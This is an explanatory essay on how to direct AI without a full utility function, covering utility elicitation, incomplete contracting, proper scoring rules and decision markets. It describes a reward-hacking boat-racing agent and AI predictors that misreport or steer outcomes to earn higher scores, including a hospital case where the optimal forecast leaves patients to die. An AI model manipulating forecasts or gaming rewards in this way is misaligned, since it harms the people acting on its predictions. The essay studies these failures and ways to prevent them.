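# Specifying human values for AI without a full utility function over all outcomes

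## Utility functions, outcomes and scoring rules

Specifying human values for an AI means stating what people want in a form that a machine can act on. The standard tool for this in economics and decision theory is the utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. An outcome is one of the mutually exclusive ways things may turn out after an action. An AI that has a utility function and the probability of each outcome under each action can rank its available actions by expected utility. For each action, it multiplies every outcome's number by its probability and adds the products to get the expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest total.

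A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and nobody knows how to supply all those numbers for any but narrow decisions. Researchers have looked for ways to direct an AI without a full utility function. Some propose having the AI only make predictions, rewarding it for accuracy, and letting people choose the actions. Others start from preferences about single events, incomplete rankings, or people's answers to a limited set of questions.

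### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The numbers in a utility function come from choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the procedure with three holiday destinations. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

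In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly when this works for all outcomes together. Their theorem concerns a person's preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds one at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
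- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of A, with C otherwise. This holds for every C and every p.

A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof generalises the holiday example. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. Continuity guarantees that each outcome in between has a matching gamble between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that gamble. Independence allows each outcome in a lottery to be replaced by its matching gamble. Every lottery then reduces to a single gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance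 of the best in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4 and the traveller would make the same choices. If u represents someone's preferences, so does a·u + b for any b and any positive a. Preferences therefore determine utilities only up to a choice of scale and zero point, much like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A utility of 0.75 means nothing by itself, and we cannot compare one person's 0.75 with another's, because one traveller may love Cardiff while the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

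Each axiom except perhaps Transitivity has serious doubters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a person should be able to compare making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty, as Completeness requires. Some proposals for AI objectives deliberately leave such pairs unranked. Continuity implies that a small enough risk of death is worth taking for $10. Many people reject this when asked, but they accept such a risk when they cross the street to pick up a $10 bill.

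The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous counterexample to Independence. In the first of two choices, people can take $2,400 for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they can take a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people prefer the certain sum in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. But replacing a 66% chance of $2,400 with nothing in both options of the first choice produces the second, and under Independence that replacement should not change which option a person prefers. No utility function fits both preferences, so a designer who writes one for such a person has to overrule one of them.

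Even for someone who satisfies every axiom, the theorem only converts existing preferences over all the lotteries into numbers. The person still has to have those preferences and report them.

### Twenty features, a million outcomes

Suppose a city wants an AI to help with its planning and describes each outcome by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the hospital stays open and whether the river floods. The features combine into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 outcomes, which form about 550 billion pairs. If the city's preferences are transitive, it doesn't have to compare every pair, because it can sort the outcomes with about 20 million comparisons. But sorting only ranks the outcomes and doesn't show how much better one is than another. To assign utilities, the city must answer a lottery question about every outcome except the best and the worst, which would take about six years at one question a minute,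 eight hours a day. Twenty features is also very few. With 300, the number of outcomes has 91 digits.

The questions are also hard to answer. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, observe that people cannot manage comparisons between full outcomes once these have more than a handful of attributes. Their field, the elicitation of preferences (finding out what someone values by asking), relies on shortcuts. The most common one is to assume that the features contribute separately:

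u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

Each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if absent. The city has to supply 20 weights instead of a million utilities.

This shortcut works only under the strong assumption that the city is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each feature the same probability, regardless of how the features are combined. Suppose a city has two bridges. In one lottery, both bridges stay open with probability 1/2 and both close with probability 1/2. In another, exactly one bridge stays open, chosen by a coin toss. Each bridge has a 50% chance of staying open in both lotteries, so the weighted sums are equal. But most residents would much prefer the second lottery, because it always leaves them a way across the river.

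A weaker assumption works for this example. Under what Braziunas and Boutilier call generalized additive independence, features that interact go into a group with its own table of values, and the utilities of the groups add up. If the bridges interact only with each other, they need a table of four numbers and the other 18 features keep their weights, which brings the city's total to 22 numbers. This requires knowing which features interact. When groups overlap, their tables are also not unique, because adding any amount that depends on the shared feature to one group's table and subtracting it from the other's leaves every total unchanged. A question like "how good is this combination?" then has no definite answer until the questioner holds the neighbouring features at agreed levels. Braziunas and Boutilier worked out questions that do this and ran them on a problem with 26 variables, fast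 enough for use with a live respondent. Putting the groups on a common scale still takes some questions about full outcomes.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion, that specifying a complete utility function is fundamentally impossible. It gives the example of a shopper who lists 24 criteria for a purchase but still has to score the product on each, weight the criteria against one another, and worry that they may not add up at all. In open environments, it argues, interacting variables produce a combinatorial explosion of outcomes. This seems right as an argument against listing a value for each outcome, but it doesn't rule out utility functions, because a short formula can assign a value to every one of a million outcomes, as the 20 weights do. It is harder to tell whether the formula is correct, because nobody can check more than a small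 fraction of what it implies.

### What a mistake costs

Small errors in a written utility function do limited harm. Suppose the written utility of every outcome is within a small amount e of the true one. An AI that maximises the written function will then choose an action whose true expected utility is at most 2e below the best available. Slightly wrong weights mostly change choices between options of nearly equal value.

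A feature missing from the list has a weight of zero, however much people care about it, and a maximiser will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain in something listed. The 2018 post *What is ambitious value learning?* warns that even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results. This is compatible with the 2e guarantee if "small" describes the mistake and not its effect on the utilities, since leaving out one line can misstate the utilities of half the outcomes.

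Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argued that economists and lawyers had faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Ideally, an employer would sign a complete contingent contract, which fixes the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are never complete because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, courts cannot verify some relevant facts, and sometimes both sides would rather renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found a counterpart in AI for each of these reasons, and called reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

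One of their examples is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. It trained in an empty room, but now a vase stands on its route. Going round takes longer and the reward function contains nothing about vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover with an equally brief contract would walk round the vase, because law, custom and the risk of being fired fill in what the contract leaves out. Something similar had already happened in software when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle through the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

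Their comparison also casts doubt on the plan of writing down what one can and improving the list later. Economists had shown that strengthening the incentive for the measurable part of a job can make people do the rest of it worse. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores teach to the test, and a fixed salary may serve the pupils better. Similarly, rewarding a self-driving car more strongly for speed could make it treat other drivers worse if nobody knows how to reward courtesy.

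Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the analogy is weak in one respect, because a worker has their own interests while an AI's goal comes from its designer. They answer that a conflict of interests still arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people value, since the AI then succeeds by a different measure from theirs. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to large language models, for which a complete contract would need a correct reward for every input-output pair.

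One response is to let the machine find the list itself. Ambitious value learning, the subject of the 2018 post, would infer a utility function from human behaviour. To do better than people, the AI would also need an account of which of their actions were mistakes. Heylighen thinks language models already absorb human values from their training text, without an explicit utility function. Either way, the AI acts on a learned version of human values, and gaps in that version can do the same damage as gaps in a written one. A different response is to give the AI a job that requires no values.

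### Paying for accuracy

The job is prediction. A predictor, which may be an AI system or a human expert, reports a probability for each outcome. When one of the outcomes occurs, a formula called a scoring rule turns the report into a reward. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definitions. Write p for the reported probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, and S(p, i) for the reward when outcome i occurs. The rule is proper if reporting one's true beliefs gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. Two strictly proper rules dominate the literature:

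- the logarithmic score, S(p, i) = log pᵢ
- the Brier score, S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + … + pₘ²) − 1

The Brier score is the negative of the sum of squared differences between the reported probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Some authors write scoring rules as penalties to be minimised. For example, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines the Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast as (p − y)², where p is the reported probability of yes and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. This is half the size of the version above with the sign reversed, and it favours the same reports.

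Suppose a predictor believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. If it reports 70%, its Brier score will be −0.18 if rain comes and −0.98 if the day stays dry. By its own lights it expects 0.7 × (−0.18) + 0.3 × (−0.98) = −0.42. Other reports do worse under both rules:

| Reported chance of rain | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.693 |
| 70% | −0.42 | −0.611 |
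| 90% | −0.50 | −0.765 |
| 100% | −0.60 | minus infinity |

Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the reward is the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. An honest report of 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a false report of 100% earns 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this linear score as an example of an intuitively appealing rule that lacks the property.

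The logarithmic and Brier scores are also symmetric, meaning that relabeling the outcomes and moving their probabilities with them doesn't change the score. If one predictor gives rain a 70% chance, another gives an outbreak of plague a 70% chance, and both events occur, each predictor gets a Brier score of −0.18 and a logarithmic score of −0.357. The scores depend only on the probabilities and which outcome occurred, not on how bad that outcome is.

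A strictly proper scoring rule can still encode values. Gneiting and Raftery note that such a rule stays strictly proper when one adds a term that depends only on the outcome. Suppose the rule adds five points whenever no plague occurs. As long as the report has no influence on the plague, the predictor cannot gain the bonus by lying, so honest reporting is still its only optimal strategy. But the predictor now has a stake in there being no plague, and the designer had to decide how large that stake should be. A designer who sets a bonus for every outcome is writing a utility function again. The statistician Robert Winkler recommended asymmetric rules because symmetric ones do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately, but keeping values out of the rule requires symmetry.

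Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, wants symmetric rules because they avoid the need to establish preferences over all outcomes. In his model, a principal, the person or group whose values should decide, has several possible actions. For each action, the predictor supplies a conditional prediction, which is a probability distribution over outcomes given that the principal takes that action. The principal compares the distributions and picks the one they like best. Hudson makes the strong assumption that the principal's preferences over distributions are complete and transitive, but the principal never has to write them out. With ten actions, the principal can find the best one in nine comparisons, whereas the city's list contains 550 billion pairs.

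Under this arrangement, a single predictor rewarded by a symmetric rule can sometimes gain by steering the principal's choice. Someone also still has to specify which outcomes the forecast should cover, as Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) point out in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*. If the principal doesn't ask about plague, an honest forecast will omit it. Even if honest prediction is possible, it is still unclear whether people can avoid writing out a list of their values by rewarding the AI only for accuracy and making the choice themselves.

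## One AI predictor paid only for accuracy

The simplest version of this idea is an oracle AI, which makes predictions and pursues no goals of its own. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracle AIs in 2012. The form considered here is a single predictor with a symmetric scoring rule.

Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a prominent current design. Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor can forecast what the patch would do, but causing those effects would not raise its reward in training.

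Forecasts that people use to make decisions usually affect the outcomes they predict, so a predictor with no stake in an outcome may still have a reason to interfere with it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A performative prediction is one that affects the outcome it predicts. Hudson's examples are inflation forecasts, which change what consumers buy and therefore inflation, and crime forecasts, which change where police go and therefore crime. Designers can't simply remove this influence. As *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out, people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them.

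Hudson's main example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to every patient whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate. If the predictor reports 90%, the patient gets the care and the chance drops to 20%. If it reports 20%, the patient gets no extra care and the chance is 90%. Some inaccurate forecasts still score better than others:

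| Reported chance of death | Extra care | Real chance of death | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 90% | −1.16 |
| 70% | no | 90% | −0.26 |
| 71% | yes | 20% | −0.84 |
| 90% | yes | 20% | −1.30 |

A predictor that maximises its score will report exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger the care. Nine in ten of these patients will then die, when two in ten would have died with the care. The predictor scores better when the patient's fate is close to its forecast, whether the patient lives or dies.

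The sharp threshold makes this example extreme, but gradual influence also rewards inaccuracy. Suppose a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it forecasts 70%, the real chance is 70%, and each percentage point it adds to the forecast frightens enough depositors to raise the real chance by a quarter of a point. The accurate forecast has an expected Brier score of −0.42. If the AI reports 80%, the real chance rises to 72.5% and the expected score to −0.41. Exaggerating raises the expected score because it makes the run more likely and therefore easier to predict. For a small exaggeration, this gain outweighs the loss of accuracy, because the gain grows in proportion to the exaggeration while the penalty for the error grows with its square.

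Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this is the normal case. They call a forecast a fixed point if it is accurate once its own influence has taken effect, like the 70% in the newspaper example. They showed that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point where some other forecast scores higher. They also considered cases where the forecast's influence varies smoothly with the forecast and is drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution. In these cases, with probability 1, no forecast that gives every outcome some chance is both accurate and optimal.

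The errors can be large. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes and the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score. The optimal forecast differed from the real probabilities by 0.10 on average, about as much as in the newspaper example by the same measure. For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can find a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as desired. But such a rule rewards accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

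A predictor that reports only fixed points may still have several to choose from. In another bank example by Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each be accurate if announced. Their Brier scores are −0.18, −0.48 and −0.18, so the predictor scores equally well whether it makes a run unlikely or very likely. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes that an oracle should answer with a set of values in such cases. The oracle then no longer chooses how likely a run is, but depositors learn much less from its answer.

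### Asking about each action separately

The answer to the hospital's question depended on how the hospital would respond to it. The hospital can instead ask for two conditional predictions, the chance of death with the extra care and the chance without it. Both answers, 20% and 90%, are correct whatever the hospital does after reading them.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls this property forecast-invariance. It means that, given the action, the probabilities of the outcomes don't depend on the forecast. One of the paper's examples is a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above one half. If distancing always prevents an outbreak and one always happens without it, no single forecast can be right. A forecaster can still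 be right by giving a separate forecast for each action, predicting an outbreak without distancing and no outbreak with it.

They also showed that if we know only which variables can influence which others, this solution guarantees that a correct forecast exists only if someone who knows the action would learn nothing more about the outcome from the forecast. The hospital could easily violate this condition. If nurses check less often on a patient with a 90% forecast, the forecast affects the patient's chances even after the decision about extra care. The hospital would have to ask about care and nursing checks together.

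Even when the questions cover everything, conditional predictions create a new problem. The hospital takes only one of the two actions, so it tests only one of the two forecasts. Suppose the predictor correctly reports a 90% chance of death without the care but falsely reports 95% with it. The hospital wants fewer deaths, so it withholds the care. Nine in ten patients die, as predicted, and the predictor's expected Brier score is −0.18. If it had reported honestly, the hospital would have given the care, and its expected score would have been a worse −0.32. The predictor would look excellent in the hospital's records because its false forecast concerns a treatment that nobody received.

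### The two-action example

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described this conflict of interest in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, which Hudson retells, a principal chooses between two actions and wants outcome 1 to happen. The chance of outcome 1 is 50% under action 1 and 25% under action 2. The predictor knows these chances, and the principal takes whichever action the predictor reports as more likely to lead to outcome 1.

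With honest reports, the principal takes action 1, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is

0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5 = −0.693

Now suppose the predictor reports 20% for action 1 and stays honest about action 2. The principal takes action 2, and the expected score is

0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 = −0.562

The predictor does better, and the principal's chance of getting outcome 1 falls by half. For the same example, Boeken and colleagues calculated Brier scores of −0.25 for honesty and about −0.19 for the false report. Their version of the score is half the size of the one in the hospital table, so these figures correspond to −0.50 and −0.375 on the table's scale.

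The false report doesn't lower the predictor's score because it concerns the action that the principal doesn't take. The predictor could also try to get the principal to take action 2 by overstating its merits. It would have to report more than 50% for action 2, and that report would be scored against the outcome. A report of 51% has an expected logarithmic score of −0.703, slightly worse than the score for honest reporting.

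Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when combined with the max decision rule, under which the principal takes the action whose predicted distribution they most prefer. A scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper with this decision rule if honest reporting always achieves the highest expected score, and every report that achieves that score leads to the principal's best action and is accurate about that action.

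The principal cannot test the forecasts for actions not taken, and scoring them anyway does not help. Boeken and colleagues extended an earlier result by Othman and Sandholm to show that if the principal always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecasts, a proper scoring rule can depend on the untested forecasts only through the action they lead to.

### Why symmetric rules reward predictability

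The problem comes from the shape of G(q), the expected score of an honest report when the true probabilities are q. For any fixed report, the expected score is an average of the scores for each outcome, weighted by q. With two outcomes, this is a straight line when plotted against the probability of the first outcome. Under a strictly proper rule, the honest report always has the highest expected score, so G at each point is the height of the highest line there. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines bends upwards, so G is convex. Strict properness makes it strictly convex, which means it has no straight stretches.

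By symmetry, an honest predictor scores worst when all outcomes are equally likely. With two outcomes, relabelling them leaves the score unchanged, so G is the same at 25% as at 75%. Since G is strictly convex, it must be lower at 50%, halfway between them. The same argument works for any number of outcomes, because averaging a distribution over all possible relabellings gives every outcome the same probability.

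Every symmetric rule that is strictly proper for the chosen action therefore fails in the two-action example. Action 1 leads to a 50% chance, where G is lowest, and the predictor can always avoid it by making a false report about action 1. A constant G would remove the incentive to lie, but a rule with a constant G cannot be strictly proper.

Leaving values out of the scoring rule doesn't make the predictor indifferent between outcomes, because it scores higher when the outcome is easier to predict. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest report scores −0.693 on average when the chance is 50% and −0.056 when it is 99%, whether the likely outcome is a plague or no plague. Hudson notes the worst case, that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one".

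The conflict arises only when the principal prefers the action whose outcome is harder to predict. If the extra care in the hospital lowered the chance of death to 5%, an honest predictor would expect a Brier score of −0.095 with the care and −0.18 without it, so it would have no reason to mislead anyone. The conflict is therefore less worrying for decisions where the best option is also the safest than for those where people may prefer an experimental treatment or an open-ended reform whose outcome nobody can predict.

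The main ways around the theorem each change part of the arrangement. The principal can choose partly at random, reward the predictor based on results, or score two predictors against each other.

### Other ways of reacting to a forecast

The max decision rule is one way to respond to predictions. Boeken and colleagues asked whether a scoring rule could guarantee accuracy without any assumption about how people respond. They assumed forecast-invariance and considered two kinds of response, one where the forecast fully determines the action and one where every action has some chance of being taken whatever the forecast. They studied scoring rules that depend only on the forecast for the action taken and on the outcome that follows.

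Their theorem applies to any such rule S for which there are two distributions P₀ and P₁, and a false forecast F of P₁, such that

S(P₀, P₀) < S(F, P₁) < S(P₁, P₁)

Here S(F, P₁) is the expected score of reporting F when the truth is P₁. The condition means that a false forecast about something easy to predict scores better than a true forecast about something hard to predict. Under the Brier rule, for example, an honest forecast of a fifty-fifty event scores −0.50. For an event with a 10% chance, a forecast of 20% scores −0.20 and an honest forecast scores −0.18. For every rule that meets the condition, people could respond to forecasts in some way that makes the predictor score best by giving a false forecast for the action they take.

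This is worse than in the two-action example, where the forecast for the chosen action was at least true. However, the proof relies on a principal who decides in a way few people would. With the numbers above, the principal would take the easily predicted action if its forecast is exactly 20%, and the fifty-fifty action otherwise. The theorem still rules out any guarantee that holds for every kind of response. It also doesn't assume symmetry, so making the rule asymmetric is not enough to escape it. Adding some randomness to the choice of action while keeping the same rule is not enough either.

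Boeken and colleagues also found a remedy that needs only one predictor. In their version of the Brier score, the expected penalty for reporting f when the true chance is p splits into two parts:

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part measures the error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. In the two-action example, the error for the chosen action is zero under both reports, so the difference between −0.25 and −0.19 comes entirely from the second part. If the principal estimates the second part and removes it from the penalty, the predictor no longer gains by steering towards predictable outcomes.

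The estimate requires at least two outcomes for each action taken, all under the same forecast. A hospital that treats many similar patients can collect these outcomes, but a government deciding once whether to go to war cannot. The remedy also gives the predictor no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth about actions that nobody takes, such as the extra care.

### Does training reward influence?

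All these results concern the forecast with the highest expected score. A sceptic can object that a trained neural network doesn't choose its forecasts to maximise their expected score, because ordinary training never rewards it for influencing the world.

Much of this is true. Language models learn to predict text by gradient descent on the logarithmic score. After each outcome, this method adjusts the model towards the forecast that would have scored better given what happened. It ignores that a different forecast might have changed the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions this kind of training leads to fixed points. The newspaper's AI would settle at the accurate 70%, not the higher-scoring 80%. In the original hospital example, where no accurate forecast exists, the AI would drift back and forth across the threshold.

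But this depends on the training method. Policy gradients, a common technique in reinforcement learning, make a forecast more likely if it scored well, even if it did so by changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues expect this technique to lead to the optimal forecast, which in the newspaper example is 80%. Developers already use reinforcement learning on language models, and using it to train a model on live forecasts would reward influencing the outcome. Training on questions whose answers were already settled would avoid this.

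Hudson lists four routes by which a predictor could come to manipulate outcomes without anyone intending it. In one, the model searches through possible forecasts and picks the one with the highest expected score, either by design or because it learned to do so. The theorems apply directly to such a model. Hudson tested how the incentive to manipulate affects small neural networks in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. When training took account of a forecast's effect on the principal's choice, the networks became very accurate about the action the principal took. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving. Hudson deliberately built the incentive into the training, so the experiment is evidence of the damage it does, not of how likely it is to arise.

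Another of the routes, selection among models, has better evidence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave a learner two random quantities to predict, both with an average of zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step, so the learner could give a bad forecast now to make its later task easier. With ordinary gradient descent, it did not. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners now gave the bad forecast, although the measure of accuracy had not changed.

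Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training led to earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. Moving the learners between copies of the environment fixed the problem in the simple test but did not work well in the recommender. Hudson adds that economic competition can select predictors in the same way. For example, a hospital that renews its contract with whichever predictor has the best record would keep the one that falsely predicts that the extra care won't help.

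A predictor could also become manipulative through generalisation. If all its training data are historical, its reports cannot change the answers, so a model that reports its beliefs behaves the same in training as one that reports whatever will score best. The two behave differently only when people start acting on the forecasts, after training has ended. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge, as a limit to their result, that a model can have the right incentives on every training example and still pursue a different objective on new questions. Hudson's remaining route, that developers build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating, is more speculative.

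Scientist AI is designed to block several of these routes at once. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes its training as consequence-invariant, meaning that the training objective and every update depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior. The predictor's answers in use never produce training updates, and their results never influence which predictors the developers build or keep next. This rules out selection, provided that the developers ignore a predictor's record on live forecasts, even though customers would want to see that record first. Generalisation is harder to rule out because the fixed dataset only covers the past. The predictor is meant to approximate the correct probabilities given the data, and the design's safety depends on it doing so on new questions too.

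Even a predictor that never manipulates anyone can leave the hospital with a false forecast. Suppose its first few cases suggest, by bad luck, that the extra care makes patients worse. The hospital then stops giving the care, so it never sees more outcomes that could correct the forecast.

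## Choosing partly at random so that every prediction can be tested

The hospital could correct a false forecast about the extra care if it kept using both options. For example, it could follow the forecasts for 99% of patients and do the opposite for a randomly chosen 1%. Eventually it would be able to check the forecast against the outcomes of patients who received the care.

Randomness alone does not remove the predictor's incentive to mislead. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how to remove it. The principal gives every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are, a condition called full support. The principal then divides the predictor's score by the probability of the action taken, which statisticians call inverse-probability weighting.

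Chen and colleagues designed this method for decision markets, where experts take turns revising a forecast for each action and earn money for improving on the previous one. In their example, a manager will hire one of two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The expert earns nothing by reporting this honestly, because the manager hires B and cancels the bets on A. The expert does better by lowering the forecast for B below 70%, so that the manager hires A and pays for the improved forecast.

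### Why the division works

Suppose there are two actions, which the principal takes with probabilities d₁ and d₂. Let E₁ be the average score of the predictor's forecast for action 1 if the principal takes action 1, and E₂ the same for action 2. With the division, the predictor's expected score is

d₁ × (E₁ / d₁) + d₂ × (E₂ / d₂) = E₁ + E₂

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor's expected score is the same as if the principal took both actions and scored both forecasts in full. The predictor can still influence which action the principal favours, but this no longer changes its expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, each forecast's expected score is highest only when the forecast is honest, so the predictor can maximise the total only by making both forecasts honestly.

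*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and weighting its score in inverse proportion to that chance.

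In the two-action example, the true chances of the outcome the principal wants are 50% under action 1 and 25% under action 2. The profitable lie was to report 20% for action 1. Suppose the principal now takes the better-looking action with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01. The expected logarithmic scores are:

| | Honest reports | 20% reported for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured action | 1 | 2 |
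| Expected score without the division | −0.692 | −0.566 |
| Expected score with the division | −1.255 | −1.479 |

Without the division, the predictor still scores better on average by lying. With it, an honest predictor expects a score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255, whichever action the principal favours. Lying replaces the −0.693 with −0.916, the average score of a 20% forecast for an event with a 50% chance. The principal will probably never take action 1 after hearing the lie, but if it does, it multiplies the score by 100.

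Chen and colleagues also proved that full support is necessary to make honesty about every action the only best strategy. Suppose some action has no chance of being taken, and two experts disagree only about that action. Any report then earns both experts the same on average, so the same report is best for both, but it cannot match both their beliefs. The principal can take the preferred action with a probability as close to 1 as they like, but not exactly 1.

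Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested the method on simulated learners. The principal chose between two urns and wanted one of the red type. Several agents with private evidence about the urns took turns revising the forecasts. They learned by policy gradients, a kind of training that can reward a predictor for its influence. With random choice and weighted scores, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When the principal always took the urn with the better forecast, they manipulated the forecasts, although the decisions were often still surprisingly good. Some evidence also comes from laboratory markets with human participants. ElKashef (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, found that these markets combined the participants' private information, and that how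 well they did so depended on whether the decision rule rewarded honesty.

### What the random choice costs

In the hospital example, 20% of patients die with the extra care and 90% die without it. If the hospital withholds the care from 1% of patients, about seven more people will die for every thousand patients. In a clinical trial, doctors assign treatments at random because they don't yet know which is better. This hospital would already have an honest forecast of which is better, and would act against it for some patients to keep the predictor's forecasts honest.

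The principal can reduce the harm by making bad actions less likely. But someone has to decide how small a chance of each bad action is tolerable, and that depends on how bad the action is. So although the scoring rule stays symmetric, choosing the probabilities requires some of the value judgements that the rule was supposed to avoid.

Chen and colleagues conceded in 2011 that a manager would have to risk hiring the slower developer, and called this "simply not credible behavior". Credibility matters because the predictor responds to what it expects the principal to do. Suppose a committee announces a 1% chance for the worse-looking action but overrules four out of five draws that select it. The real chance is then 0.2%, but the score is still calculated using 1%. In the two-action example, an honest prediction now scores −0.811 on average and the lie scores −0.750, so the predictor again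 does better by lying.

The same arithmetic applies to a principal who means well but doesn't know the probabilities. Hudson points out that human decision makers may be unable to say exactly how likely they were to take each action. Estimating the probabilities from past choices doesn't fully solve this, because Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate of the weighted score exists. A random number generator would solve the problem if the principal always took the action it selected. Chen and colleagues noted in 2014 that the principal doesn't have to fix the probabilities beforehand. The principal can read the forecasts, choose any probabilities above zero, draw an action at random and divide the score by the probability used.

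Small probabilities also produce very large scores. In the two-action example, an honest predictor scores −0.70 when the principal takes action 1. In the 1% of cases where the principal takes action 2, it scores either −29 or −139. When the predictors are people, the principal needs enough money to cover such large payouts. Suppose a market scores forecasts by their squared error and pays experts $1,000 for each point by which they reduce it. If they move the forecast for an unpopular action from 50% to 25%, they can earn at most $187.50 before the payment is divided by the action's probability. If the action has a 1% chance, the principal must be able to pay $18,750, and if it has a 0.1% chance, $187,500. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the budget. The principal gives each action the smallest probability that the budget can cover and adds the remaining probability to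 the preferred action.

Rewarding an AI costs no money, but the large scores slow down its training. Hudson writes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data. If the rare action has a 1% chance of being chosen at each decision, there is a 37% chance that it is never tested in a hundred decisions. If it has a 0.01% chance of being chosen, the chance that it is never tested rises to 99%. The number of decisions needed to measure the average score to a given precision grows roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest probability.

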